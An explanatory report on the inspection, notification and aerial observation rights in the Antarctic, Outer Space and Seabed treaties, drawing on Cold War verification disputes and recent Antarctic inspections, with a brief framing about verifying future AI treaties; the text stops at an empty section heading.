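# Inspection and observation rights in the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, and their lessons for AI verification

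## What are the three treaties, and what does each let states check?

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 are Cold War agreements that keep weapons out of remote places before an arms race can start there. The United States and the Soviet Union joined all three. Each treaty gives its members a legal right to check on one another, but the rights differ. In Antarctica, observers from one state may visit another state's base at any time. On the Moon, visitors have to give notice first. On the deep seabed, states may observe others' activities and demand talks if something looks suspicious, but they generally cannot enter an installation without agreement.

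Like the Cold War rivals, governments trying to limit advanced AI by treaty would each want evidence that the others were complying, but would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into their own most sensitive buildings.

### What the treaties ban, and where

Twelve governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty* in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force on 23 June 1961. It covers the area south of 60 degrees South, including ice shelves, but does not affect states' existing rights on the high seas there. It permits only peaceful activity and bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the military ban covers "any measures of a military nature", not just bases, manoeuvres and tests. Soldiers and military equipment may still be used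 to support research, so an inspector cannot treat a uniform or a navy ship as a violation in itself.

Seven of the twelve signatories had already claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty freezes those claims without settling them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Antarctic Treaty*, the treaty had 57 parties in 2024. Of these, 29 were Consultative Parties, which take part in decisions because they are original signatories or do substantial research in Antarctica. Only Consultative Parties may send inspectors.

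The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and, as Defense Daily notes, entered into force on 10 October that year. Its arms control rules are stricter on the Moon and other celestial bodies than in orbit. In orbit it bars only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so an ordinary explosive weapon on a satellite would not break that rule. On the Moon and other celestial bodies it bars all military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres. States have a right to visit each other's stations, equipment and vehicles there, but no article lets one state inspect another's satellite in orbit. A party may ask to observe the flight of another's space objects, on terms the two would have to agree.

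The *Seabed Treaty* opened for signature on 11 February 1971 and entered into force on 18 May 1972. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, along with any structure specifically designed to store, test or launch them. Inside the zone, the ban does not bind the coastal state. The treaty deliberately leaves conventional military equipment lawful everywhere. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history carried by the Federation of American Scientists, records that the Soviet Union initially proposed banning all military uses of the deep seabed, but the United States considered submarine surveillance systems fixed to the ocean floor essential to its defence.

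### The vocabulary of checking

Verification means finding out whether other parties are keeping an agreement, by any method from satellite images to site visits. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says that verification detects cheating, deters it, and lets honest parties show that they comply. Imperfect verification can still deter, because a government planning a violation can never be sure that nobody will notice. The handbook's practical test is whether a system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough for the other parties to respond.

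An on-site inspection is a visit by people entitled to enter a place and check it for compliance. It is unannounced if the inspected state has no right to know the place and time in advance.

Notice can mean two different duties, and a treaty can require either one without the other. Advance notification requires a state to report its own activities. Antarctic Treaty parties, for instance, must tell one another beforehand about their expeditions and any military personnel or equipment they plan to bring, and must also report the stations their nationals occupy. This helps inspectors decide where to go. Notice of a visit requires a state to tell the host before it inspects, which gives the host time to change what the inspectors will see.

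Reciprocity means that a state claiming access must grant the same access in return. UNIDIR describes it as the usual rule in arms control. It restrains both sides in negotiations, because every government would like to inspect its rivals closely but can expect only as much access as it is willing to give.

National technical means are a state's own methods of watching from outside, such as satellites and underwater sensors. The term is also a euphemism for intelligence gathering, and negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. *Technology and politics*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that American negotiators usually explained this by saying that Moscow would not accept US listening posts in third countries as legitimate, while Washington would not accept a definition that excluded them. These methods spare the host a foreign visitor, but they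 favour rich states. According to FAS, smaller states doubted during the seabed talks that they could check for violations at all, and the treaty lets them ask another party for help.

### Why inspection divided the Cold War rivals

The dispute over whether to ban atomic weapons or establish controls first dates from 1946. On 14 June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The United States would hand over control in stages, as the authority became able to do its work. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons first and leave methods of enforcement until afterwards. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, written in the mid-1980s, traces the next four decades of argument back to this exchange. The United States saw little value in a promise to disarm without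 a working way to check it, while the Soviet Union considered it spying to check a country's weapons while the country still needed them.

American and Soviet positions on inspection hardened. According to a history held by the NRO, the US agency that runs spy satellites, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in all its arms talks with Moscow from 1946 to 1970. The Soviet Union usually answered that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. In the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin made a similar objection, saying the Americans wanted to argue about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. In 1962 Time was still reporting the Soviet complaint that inspection was "legalized espionage".

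The Soviet fear was well founded. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each country fly reconnaissance aircraft freely over the other. The stated aim was to reduce the danger of surprise attack. Documents cited by SIPRI show that senior American officials really did fear one, but also that the US Air Force's bomber command was short of accurate targets in the Soviet Union. The command could therefore have used photographs taken to reassure Washington to choose where to strike. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), in *Verification*, give that as Moscow's reason for refusing. They were Soviet foreign ministry officials, writing after their government had changed its mind about inspection. They explain that when the United States had far more atomic weapons, knowing where Soviet strategic sites were might have made a disarming first strike possible.

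For the weaker side, then, secrecy was a kind of defence. It also mattered more to Moscow than to Washington, because so much about American forces was already public. Soviet analysts could read congressional hearings, budget documents and the trade press, while American analysts had almost nothing comparable from the Soviet side. Formally equal access would have required the Soviet Union to give up more than the United States, and an offer of reciprocity did little to correct that imbalance.

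A second disagreement was about what inspectors should count. In 1961 the American adviser John McCloy and the Soviet deputy foreign minister Valerian Zorin agreed a joint statement of principles for disarmament, which promised inspectors unrestricted access without a veto. McCloy then insisted that inspectors must be able to confirm the size of the forces each side kept, as well as the destruction of the forces it gave up. Zorin replied that his government was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". Both had a point, because destroying a hundred missiles proves little if a state has hidden another hundred, but inspectors can search for hidden missiles only if they are allowed to look almost anywhere.

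When the two sides did bargain over numbers, they moved closer but still failed to agree. For a ban on nuclear tests, the United States first wanted a right to inspect the site of any seismic event that instruments could not identify. It later asked for 20 inspections a year, and eventually for seven. The Soviet Union raised its offer from none to three. Washington treated the number as a technical question about telling explosions from earthquakes, while for Moscow it was a political question about how many foreigners to let in. SIPRI cautions that the two governments were much further apart than those numbers make it seem.

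Of 22 American verification proposals in one compilation that SIPRI uses, 20 included some intrusive form of monitoring. So did six of the nine Soviet ones, contrary to the claim that Moscow would never discuss the subject. But both governments made offers they expected the other to refuse, and both used verification as an excuse when they did not want an agreement. In May 1955 the Soviet Union offered control posts at its ports, railway junctions and airfields in the first stage of disarmament. American delegates welcomed the shift but soon broke off the talks, and their government then turned to Open Skies instead. There were also doubts about how much inspection Americans would tolerate at home. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would welcome "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works", meaning its classified design shops.

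Kokeyev and Androsov concede that Soviet caution made sense only until the two arsenals reached rough parity, around the start of the 1970s, and was an anachronism after that. The policy did not really change until after 1985. All three treaties date from years when Moscow still refused inspection on its own territory.

### The three rights compared

| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty | Seabed Treaty |
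|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may inspect** | National observers sent by Consultative Parties | Representatives of any party | Any party, alone, with another's help or through the UN |
| **What is open** | All areas, stations and equipment; ships and aircraft while loading or unloading | Stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Activities beyond the 12-mile zone, for observation |
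| **Notice required** | None for a visit | "Reasonable advance notice" | None to observe |
| **Reciprocity** | No explicit condition; all Consultative Parties hold the same right | Explicit condition | No explicit condition; all parties hold the same right |
| **Who pays** | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| **What follows a doubt** | Consultation and peaceful settlement; the International Court of Justice if all sides consent | No set steps after a visit | Consultation, then further checks by agreement, then the UN Security Council |
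| **Has it been used?** | Yes, regularly | No | No publicly known inspection |

Of the three treaties, only the Antarctic Treaty gives states a right to inspect without notice. A Consultative Party must tell the others the names of its observers, who have to be its own nationals. It does not have to say where they are going or when, and it needs no suspicion of a violation. The treaty grants observers "complete freedom of access at any time". States do use this right. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts 11 on-site inspections in the 2019–20 season, of research stations, protected areas and a runway.

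The Outer Space Treaty in principle opens every installation on the Moon to visits by other parties, but the visitor must give notice so that the two sides can consult on safety and avoid disrupting the host's work. Nobody has yet made such a visit. The Seabed Treaty lets a party observe without asking, provided it does not interfere. If it sees something doubtful, it must first consult the state responsible, and any closer inspection depends on what the parties then agree. If nobody can identify an object's owner, the observing state may inspect the object after making inquiries, but it must invite other parties in the region to join. Use of the seabed right is harder to judge than use of the other two, because a navy that listens to the ocean floor with its own sensors has no reason to announce it.

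None of the three treaties has a rule on who pays for inspections, so in practice the state that wants to inspect tends to bear the costs. It needs ships and aircraft to inspect in Antarctica, and its own space programme to inspect on the Moon.

Oddly, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the strongest of these rights first, in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, and settled for weaker ones in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and the 1971 Seabed Treaty. Kokeyev and Androsov argue that the parties agreed to allow visits on the Moon because an actual visit was "hardly probable" in the foreseeable future. That cannot fully explain the Antarctic right. Scientists from twelve countries had worked in Antarctica through the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and there were occupied stations to inspect when the treaty came into force.

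## How does an Antarctic inspection work?

The first four paragraphs of Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty set the rules for inspecting Antarctic stations. A Consultative Party must tell the others whom it has appointed as observers and when an appointment ends. The treaty has no procedure for objecting to an observer and does not tie an appointment to a particular trip, so a state could keep a standing list of observers and send them to Antarctica whenever it liked.

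### Who may go in, and where

The treaty does not explain why observers must be nationals of the state that appoints them, but the rule may come from the US position in the negotiations. According to CSIS, the United States insisted on being able to organise inspections alone because it had found it difficult to run them with several other countries during the Korean War. If each state sends its own people, nobody has to assemble a neutral team before an inspection can start. States may still travel together.

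The nationality rule also fits with Article VIII, under which observers and the staff who travel with them answer only to their own country's courts for what they do in Antarctica as part of the job. Elsewhere, visitors are normally subject to local law, but governments disagree about whose law applies in Antarctica. Without Article VIII, a state with a territorial claim could have prosecuted a foreign inspector for entering a building there, and would have been exercising sovereignty by doing so. The protection does not cover acts outside the job. If two states both claim jurisdiction over such an act, they must consult immediately.

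Observers have free access, except that they may inspect ships and aircraft only "at points of discharging or embarking cargoes or personnel". An inspector may board a supply ship while its crew unloads at the ice edge, but Article VII gives no right to stop the same ship at sea. This limit is consistent with the high-seas rights that the treaty preserves, and inspectors can still check when a forbidden weapon would have to come ashore. Consultative Parties may also observe from the air.

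Article VII allows surprise inspections, though it never uses the words "surprise" or "unannounced". It lets observers inspect "at any time", and a state has to send its observers' names but no destinations or dates. A reluctant government also cannot delay an inspection by arguing about procedure. The Consultative Meeting decides by consensus, so one government could block measures to make inspections easier, but Article IX lets states use their rights whether or not the Meeting ever agrees on such measures.

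Only Consultative Parties to the Antarctic Treaty may send inspectors, but all parties must admit them. In January 2020, for example, Australian observers inspected Belarus's Mount Vechernyaya station, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020). Belarus had no right to inspect an Australian station in return, because it is not a Consultative Party.

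### The American inspection of 2020

William Muntean of the US State Department led an inspection in February 2020 and later described it for CSIS. In December 2019, the United States gave the other parties the names of the team members and their agencies. It did not disclose where the team was going or what it wanted to see.

American law forced the government to reveal a little more, because Americans need a permit to enter an Antarctic Specially Protected Area and the government has to publish each application. The National Science Foundation's *Notice of Permit Applications Received Under the Antarctic Conservation Act of 1978* (2019) came out on 27 December. It named Muntean, stated that a team of inspectors would check compliance with the treaty, and listed seven protected areas that they might enter at any time in 2020. One was at Terra Nova Bay in the Ross Sea, where the team did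 go. Three were on Ross Island, where the main US base, McMurdo, stands. The others were in Adélie Land, in Wilkes Land and on King George Island, on the far side of the continent. A careful reader would have learned that American inspectors were coming, but not which stations they would inspect.

The State Department and the Coast Guard supplied national security experts. The National Science Foundation and the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, sent experts on Antarctic operations and the environment. All of them could collect information on any subject, including those outside their expertise. Seapower (2020) reported that the Coast Guard icebreaker Polar Star carried the inspectors during its yearly resupply mission.

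The team told all three stations on its list that it was coming about 36 hours before it reached the first, South Korea's Jang Bogo. The other two were Italy's Mario Zucchelli and a station China was building on Inexpressible Island, later named Qinling. The team also inspected the protected area at Terra Nova Bay and a runway Italy was building, for a total of five sites. The tour took five days, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica* (2020), which reprinted the State Department's announcement.

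The Americans also had reasons besides security for choosing these places. Jang Bogo, the runway and the Chinese station were all new since the last American inspection in the region, in 2012. The runway interested the team because flights from New Zealand to McMurdo sometimes turn back in bad weather and could land there instead, about 200 miles from the base. In its report, the team worried most that McMurdo might have to divert people and supplies to rescue its neighbours in an emergency, so it urged the Chinese station to communicate more with the Italians and South Koreans nearby. The Americans also made a legal point by going without telling New Zealand, which claims the territory where the stations stand.

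All three stations gave the inspectors access to every part of their premises. The team found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which the treaty allows if their work is peaceful. The inspectors reported "no violations of Treaty provisions reserving Antarctica solely for peaceful purposes". The treaty requires only that observers' reports go to the Consultative Parties, but the United States also published this one, as it usually does.

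A single visit can give an incomplete picture of who is at a station. Australian observers inspected Jang Bogo on 5 January, about a month before the Americans, and the Australian Antarctic Division recorded that no military personnel supported the station's activities. The Americans did find military personnel there. Both accounts may be accurate, since staff come and go during the summer, and a soldier can be at a station without belonging to its support staff.

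### What a courtesy call costs

The three stations had no right to the 36 hours' warning, so the inspection was still legally unannounced, and Muntean calls it a surprise inspection. He describes the warning as a customary courtesy, meant to reduce disruption to the stations' work and the risk of a transport emergency. Press, a former director of Australia's Antarctic programme, and McGee, an Antarctic lawyer, write in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2026) that inspectors usually warn a facility before they arrive, for safety reasons.

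The concern for courtesy goes back to the first American inspection, in 1964, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the team to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative, and that the United States wanted that to continue. Advance notice can also make an inspection more useful, because the people who run the generators and laboratories can be there to answer questions.

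Advance notice does little to help a state hide a military base, but it could do a lot to help it hide how it uses an ordinary scientific instrument. In 36 hours a station cannot dismantle a runway or a large radar, and it would struggle to ship anything bulky away. But it could hide a crate, delete files, point an antenna somewhere else or tell its staff what not to mention. The later stations on the American tour had even longer to prepare, because the team contacted all three before it reached the first.

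Governments do not fully agree on when inspectors should give notice of a visit. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), by the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, summarises the views of nine governments and of ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups. Australia thought advance contact could be important for safety, avoiding a wasted journey and arranging local transport. The United States and ASOC stressed that states must keep the option of arriving without warning. Britain advised inspectors to follow the host's health and safety rules unless the rules stopped them from going where they needed to go.

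### Ships, weather and half a day on site

Australia's inspections in the same season show how much help even an experienced Antarctic country needs. According to the Australian Antarctic Division, four observers flew from New Zealand to McMurdo on an American aircraft on 2 January 2020. A second American plane took them to Terra Nova Bay, where Italy provided beds and helicopters. An Australian ski-plane then carried them around East Antarctica. They stayed in Russian accommodation at Molodezhnaya, a station they had come to inspect. The Belarusians drove them across the snow to Mount Vechernyaya and back, an arrangement that makes a surprise inspection difficult.

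Weather helped extend the stay at Molodezhnaya to nine days, and then delayed the team at Davis, an Australian station, until 15 February. The observers inspected six stations and left Antarctica on 27 February, eight weeks after arriving. The American team needed much less time because the three stations it inspected were close together and an icebreaker was already going to the region. But a team that relies on a resupply ship can inspect only the places the ship can reach on its way.

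Transport is also the main expense. France told the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's contact group that airfares were a small part of the problem compared with other logistics, and that experts often could not spare the time. Countries without their own ships or aircraft may struggle to organise an inspection at all. Several governments recommended joint inspections for this reason. Argentina suggested that one country could provide the transport while its partner did the research and wrote the report. Australia warned that joint trips were often harder to plan, and Germany wanted no more than three countries in a team. ASOC proposed that a state could invite foreign observers to its own stations and pay for their transport, but admitted that this would remove any surprise.

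Thirty countries operate 76 stations in Antarctica, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*, and about half of the stations are open all year. Press and McGee report that many facilities rarely receive inspectors and that some never have, largely because of the logistics. Nobody inspected Molodezhnaya station on the ground between 1983 and 2020, when an Australian team landed there.

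Inspectors may not stay long once they arrive. The Australian team inspected Jang Bogo in a morning and the Chinese site on Inexpressible Island the same afternoon. Jang Bogo can house about 65 people and has laboratories, a control room, a medical suite, workshops, warehouses and a greenhouse. The morning also included a presentation by the station leader, who then accompanied the team with his technical staff. Four people could probably spot a barracks or a missile launcher in that time, but they could hardly check what every instrument was recording. Argentina made a similar point about pollution in 2017, calling it "highly improbable" that such brief visits would detect damage that builds up over years. The same problem arises with any violation that shows up only in how people use equipment over time.

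Inspectors can lose some of their limited time to language problems. France and the United States advised that at least one inspector should speak the language of the station's staff, and South Africa suggested a translator as an alternative. The governments in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's contact group also discussed what other skills a team needs. Their list includes law, fuel tanks, sewage systems, first aid and the care of historic sites, but not weapons or military electronics, so a team with those skills might inspect a station thoroughly and still not recognise a military use of its satellite receiver.

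An inspected state can ignore the inspectors' advice. Argentina noted in the same discussions that an inspection report expresses only the opinion of the party that made it and has no binding force. France and Britain proposed asking inspected states to report two or three years later on what they had done. Still, states may act on the advice they get. The American inspectors of 2020 "strongly encouraged" China to submit the final environmental evaluation it owed for its new station. China did so in October 2021, though it is hard to know whether it would have done so anyway.

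### Advance notification, the second tier

Inspectors reach only a few stations in any season, so the treaty also requires states to report on themselves. Paragraph 5 of Article VII requires every party, Consultative or not, to give advance notice of its own expeditions, stations and military items. Each party must also report expeditions that other countries organise in its territory or send from there. Some expeditions should therefore appear in two countries' reports, which gives the other parties a way to catch an omission.

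Article III of the treaty requires parties to exchange their research plans only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", while the duty to report military personnel and equipment has no such qualification. The treaty does not define military equipment, so each government has to decide whether to report, for instance, a radio receiver that its navy also uses.

For decades governments exchanged this information in diplomatic notes. In 2012 the Consultative Meeting decided to use a website instead, the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), which the treaty's secretariat maintains. Parties also agreed to add information that the treaty does not require, such as their use of research rockets. Inspectors use the system to prepare. The American team of 2020 consulted it before visiting each site, and its report complained of a "significant disparity" in how much information countries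 entered.

CSIS found that by 2023 only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years, and the number of parties filing had fallen by 20 percent over that time. The reports usually left out some topics, including ones the treaty makes compulsory. According to the secretariat, almost no party ever reported its military personnel and equipment, or its future research plans. China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022, when it began building on Inexpressible Island, though it later reported on the two most recent seasons.

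The missing military reports also weaken inspection. When a government leaves that part of the form blank, other states cannot tell whether it sent no soldiers or did not report them. If it had declared a dozen soldiers and two radars, an inspector could count them, and a third radar would need explaining. Without a declaration, the inspector has to judge each piece of equipment with nothing to compare it to, during a visit that may last half a day. Military staff may lawfully work in Antarctica, so much of the value of a visit comes from comparing what is there with what the host reported. Muntean recommends that the secretariat or another neutral body publish a yearly account of which states have filed, and that states use inspections to check the filings.

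The Consultative Parties took up the problem at their meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, where they discussed ways to improve the exchange system and adopted a resolution. It recommends that governments "redouble efforts" to use the system for the exchanges that the treaty already requires, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). The Ministry of the Environment of Japan describes the resolution in equally mild terms, as encouragement to share more information. The communiqué mentions no deadline and no penalty for failing to file. The parties also welcomed a report on a US inspection in January 2026.

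A commentary in The Strategist, an Australian policy site, dismissed the resolution as "at best, simply a restatement of existing treaty obligations". That is a fair description of the legal duty, which dates from 1959. A better website might still lead to more reporting if governments have been leaving forms unfinished because the work is tedious, but it will not help much if they are leaving out military items on purpose. The Consultative Meeting would struggle to impose anything stricter because it decides by consensus, so the governments that have not been filing would have to agree.

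## Where does the right to observe Antarctica from the air come from?

Paragraph 4 of Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets Consultative Parties observe Antarctica from the air, anywhere and at any time. This right closely resembles Open Skies, Eisenhower's 1955 plan for mutual reconnaissance flights, but the evidence that Open Skies led to it is circumstantial.

### The offer at Geneva

On 21 July 1955, at a summit with the Soviet, British and French leaders, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments (*Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, 1955). Each would also provide facilities for the other's reconnaissance aircraft, whose crews could take as many photographs as they liked and carry them home to study. Each country could have used the other's blueprint to decide where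 to take photographs, which would then have helped it check whether the blueprint was honest.

He told the conference that nobody had yet found a way to inspect that would make certain a country had given up its nuclear weapons, and he called the flights "but a beginning". According to *Open Skies*, a history of the proposal and its later revival, the offer was also partly a test of how serious Moscow was about disarmament. His advisers had discussed it at his villa the evening before. In a memoir quoted in the State Department's records, the diplomat Livingston Merchant recalled that nobody opposed the idea and that they argued only about whether the speech should cover anything else.

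Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, turned down the proposal at a buffet that same evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the flights would only confirm the fragmentary intelligence each side already had, and would leave armaments unchanged or even let them grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that he would have paid a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

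Sergei Khrushchev (2025) writes in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* that his father also feared a nuclear attack if the West learned how weak the Soviet Union really was, a fear a leader could hardly have admitted at a summit. Khrushchev had brought home an American brochure advertising the plan, with aerial photographs taken from six miles up. The last one showed a man reading a newspaper in his courtyard. The photographs convinced Khrushchev to keep American aircraft out. This is a son's recollection, but it agrees with the Soviet officials who wrote in 1990 that Moscow had feared a disarming first strike.

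The United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission on 4 July 1956, and Soviet forces finally shot one down on 1 May 1960. Five months before the shootdown, the Soviet Union had signed the Antarctic Treaty, which allowed American aircraft to fly over Soviet stations in Antarctica.

### From the Arctic to the Antarctic

After Geneva, the United States tried to apply the idea to a smaller and emptier area, the Arctic (Hayton 1958, *Polar Problems and International Law*). In autumn 1956 it proposed reciprocal flights to observe Arctic ice in connection with the International Geophysical Year, without success. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, it offered to limit Open Skies to a zone in the Arctic. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles hoped that starting with a limited area would keep the whole process from stalling. The Soviet Union did not formally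 reject the plan but belittled it, treating the area as a wasteland not worth discussing.

The United States proposed the Arctic inspection zone again in April 1958, while the Soviet Union was complaining to the UN Security Council about armed American bombers flying over the region. The Soviet Union vetoed the proposal on 2 May, the same day the United States invited eleven governments to negotiate a treaty on Antarctica.

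By then, American officials were used to thinking of the polar regions as a place to try out aerial inspection. At least one of them worked on both Open Skies and the Antarctic treaty. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation at the Antarctic conference in 1959, had been in Geneva with Eisenhower's delegation. According to State Department records, he approved one of that delegation's telegrams the day before the Open Skies speech.

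The negotiating papers show how much the Americans wanted inspection, but they do not connect paragraph 4 with Open Skies. *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for the American delegation in October 1959, made "an effective right of inspection" of all activities in Antarctica a condition of signing. Neither that paper nor *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (Daniels, 1959) mentions aircraft or Open Skies. The memorandum records a lunch at which the Soviet ambassador told Paul Daniels, the chief American adviser on Antarctica, that he foresaw no major difficulties with the article on observers. The two governments had already moved towards dropping any limit on the number of observers.

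Some evidence even suggests the opposite. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, finds that the Eisenhower administration did not want to accept arms control in Antarctica that it might oppose elsewhere. It liked the idea that an Antarctic agreement would not affect wider disarmament talks. Phleger told Congress only later that the treaty set a precedent for disarmament and would give governments practical experience of inspection.

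The link between Open Skies and paragraph 4 is therefore an inference. The timing, the people involved and the similar wording make it reasonable, but they do not show that whoever drafted the paragraph had Eisenhower's plan in mind.

Paragraph 4 may also respond to an older dispute over who controlled Antarctic airspace. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) describes a British complaint in 1934 that nobody had applied for permission for flights by the American explorers Richard Byrd and Lincoln Ellsworth in territory claimed for New Zealand. The United States ignored the complaint and reserved its rights. It did so again in 1939, after Britain, France, Australia and New Zealand agreed among themselves on Antarctic air navigation. Under international law a state controls the airspace above its own territory, so a government with an Antarctic claim might have insisted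 that foreign observers ask permission before flying. Paragraph 4 removes that argument without deciding who owns the land. The index to the State Department's published record lists airspace among the subjects the negotiators discussed.

### Why flights over home territory needed more rules

Article VII(4) of the Antarctic Treaty allows aerial observation "at any time over any or all areas of Antarctica" by any state entitled to appoint observers. It does not limit the number of flights or the use of cameras and other sensors, and it does not require notice. Unlike the paragraphs on ground inspection, it gives the right to the state rather than to named observers. A government could therefore argue that it need not tell anyone who is on the aircraft, though without a named observer on board, nobody would have Article VIII's protection from foreign courts. The crew can also photograph ships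 at sea, which inspectors have no right to board.

The Treaty on Open Skies is much longer. President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It came into force in 2002.

| | **Antarctic Treaty, Article VII, paragraph 4** | **Treaty on Open Skies** |
|---|---|---|
| **Area** | All of Antarctica | The whole territory of every party |
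| **Number of flights** | No limit | Yearly quotas: up to 42 over the United States, and up to 42 over Russia and Belarus together |
| **Notice** | None | 72 hours before arrival, then at least 24 hours between submitting a flight plan and taking off |
| **Sensors** | No limit | Agreed types of camera, infrared scanner and radar |
| **Finest detail allowed** | No limit | 30 cm for cameras, 50 cm for infrared, 3 m for radar |
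| **Host's staff on board** | No right | Yes |
| **Sharing of images** | No specific rule | Any party may obtain copies |

An aircraft crossing Russia or the United States passes over many things that the host may lawfully own and keep secret. The negotiators of the 1992 Open Skies Treaty therefore had to decide how much visitors could learn about legal weapons while looking for signs of an attack. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but learns little about how the tank works. The notice period gives the host time to clear other air traffic and cover sensitive equipment. Quotas prevent any country from flying over a rival every week.

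These problems hardly arise in Antarctica. Because the treaty bans military bases, a sharper photograph of a station should show either a violation or something harmless. Dual-use equipment and soldiers who are there lawfully complicate this a little, but no state has a missile force in Antarctica whose position it needs to hide. Few aircraft fly there, and flights are so expensive that no quota is needed to limit them.

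No country has ever left the Antarctic Treaty, but the Treaty on Open Skies, despite all its rules, lost both of the countries for which Eisenhower had designed the original plan. The United States withdrew in November 2020. It accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and of refusing a flight over a military exercise in 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using the images to help it target infrastructure in America and Europe. Moscow had raised a similar objection to Eisenhower's plan in 1955. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get assurances that America's allies would not pass their images to Washington.

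### What Australia could see from the air

In January 2010 an Australian team used the right to observe from the air at Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station in Antarctica. Tom Maggs, one of the three inspectors, describes the visit in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia makes flying inspections*. Nobody was living at the station, and the team could not land because its ski-way, a snow runway about 12 kilometres inland, was unusable. The pilot made several low, slow passes in a small turboprop while the inspectors, in safety harnesses, looked out from the open rear ramp.

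Molodezhnaya has many large, widely spaced buildings and bulk fuel tanks. Thick snow covered much of this, and the team could make out only some of the site. Maggs writes that it was difficult to reach firm conclusions about the station's environmental state or its compliance with the treaty. The team gave Russia a full set of photographs to help it plan future work there.

On the same tour, the inspectors got a better look at Soyuz, a Russian field camp that was also empty. They had a helicopter for that part of the trip and inspected the camp on the ground. They found 12 light plywood huts that nobody seemed to have visited for several years. They also stayed three days at Japan's Syowa station and toured the buildings with the station leader. In all, they travelled more than 12,000 kilometres to inspect five sites.

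Australia observed another Russian station, Leningradskaya, from the air in 2011. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's list of inspections, this flight and the one over Molodezhnaya are the only aerial observations in the five campaigns Australia has run since 2010. The Molodezhnaya flight, at least, was clearly a substitute for a landing. It resolved little, and a ground inspection followed only in 2020.

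A low flight in clear weather can still reveal a new runway, a row of fuel tanks or vehicles that the host has not reported. Photographs from different years can show how a station has grown. But the crew cannot open a crate, read a logbook or ask a technician what an antenna is for.

### Have satellites and drones made the right redundant?

Satellites almost immediately reduced the need for paragraph 4's right of aerial observation. The United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960, ten months before the Antarctic Treaty came into force. That roll covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. States can photograph each other's territory from orbit without consent, and today even a government without satellites can buy commercial images sharp enough to show individual vehicles.

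Satellites are now usually better than aircraft for finding new construction. *Frozen Frontiers*, a 2023 study of China's polar ambitions, used commercial satellite images to show that building had resumed on Inexpressible Island. China had not been filing its annual reports, so other governments learned something from the images that China had not told them. Such images cost far less than sending an aircraft across East Antarctica.

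Aircraft still have a few advantages over satellites. They can fly under cloud and photograph a building from the side, showing doors and equipment that the roof would hide from above. Ordinary satellite photography stops during the polar night. Radar satellites can work through darkness and cloud, but their images are harder to interpret. A government can also give aerial photographs to the host, as Australia did, without revealing how good its spy satellites are.

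Paragraph 4 does not require a pilot on board, so it probably covers drones. A small drone can examine a roof or a radio mast for much less than a helicopter flight costs, but someone has to bring it within range first, and an inspector that close can usually walk in and look around. Drones are therefore most useful at places like Molodezhnaya in 2010, where a team can get near but cannot safely land. They can also disturb birds and seals, and in 2018 the Consultative Meeting adopted environmental guidelines for flying them.

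The right of aerial observation is now a useful backup, and losing it would do much less harm than losing the right to enter a station. Muntean likens the aeroplane's role in American thinking about Antarctica in 1939 to the satellite's today, as a new technology with both civilian and military uses. Governments now worry about, among other things, the ground equipment that communicates with satellites. A photograph from any height can show a dish and roughly where it points, but inspectors would at least have to enter the building to learn what the dish receives.

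## How often have Antarctic inspections been made, and what did they find?

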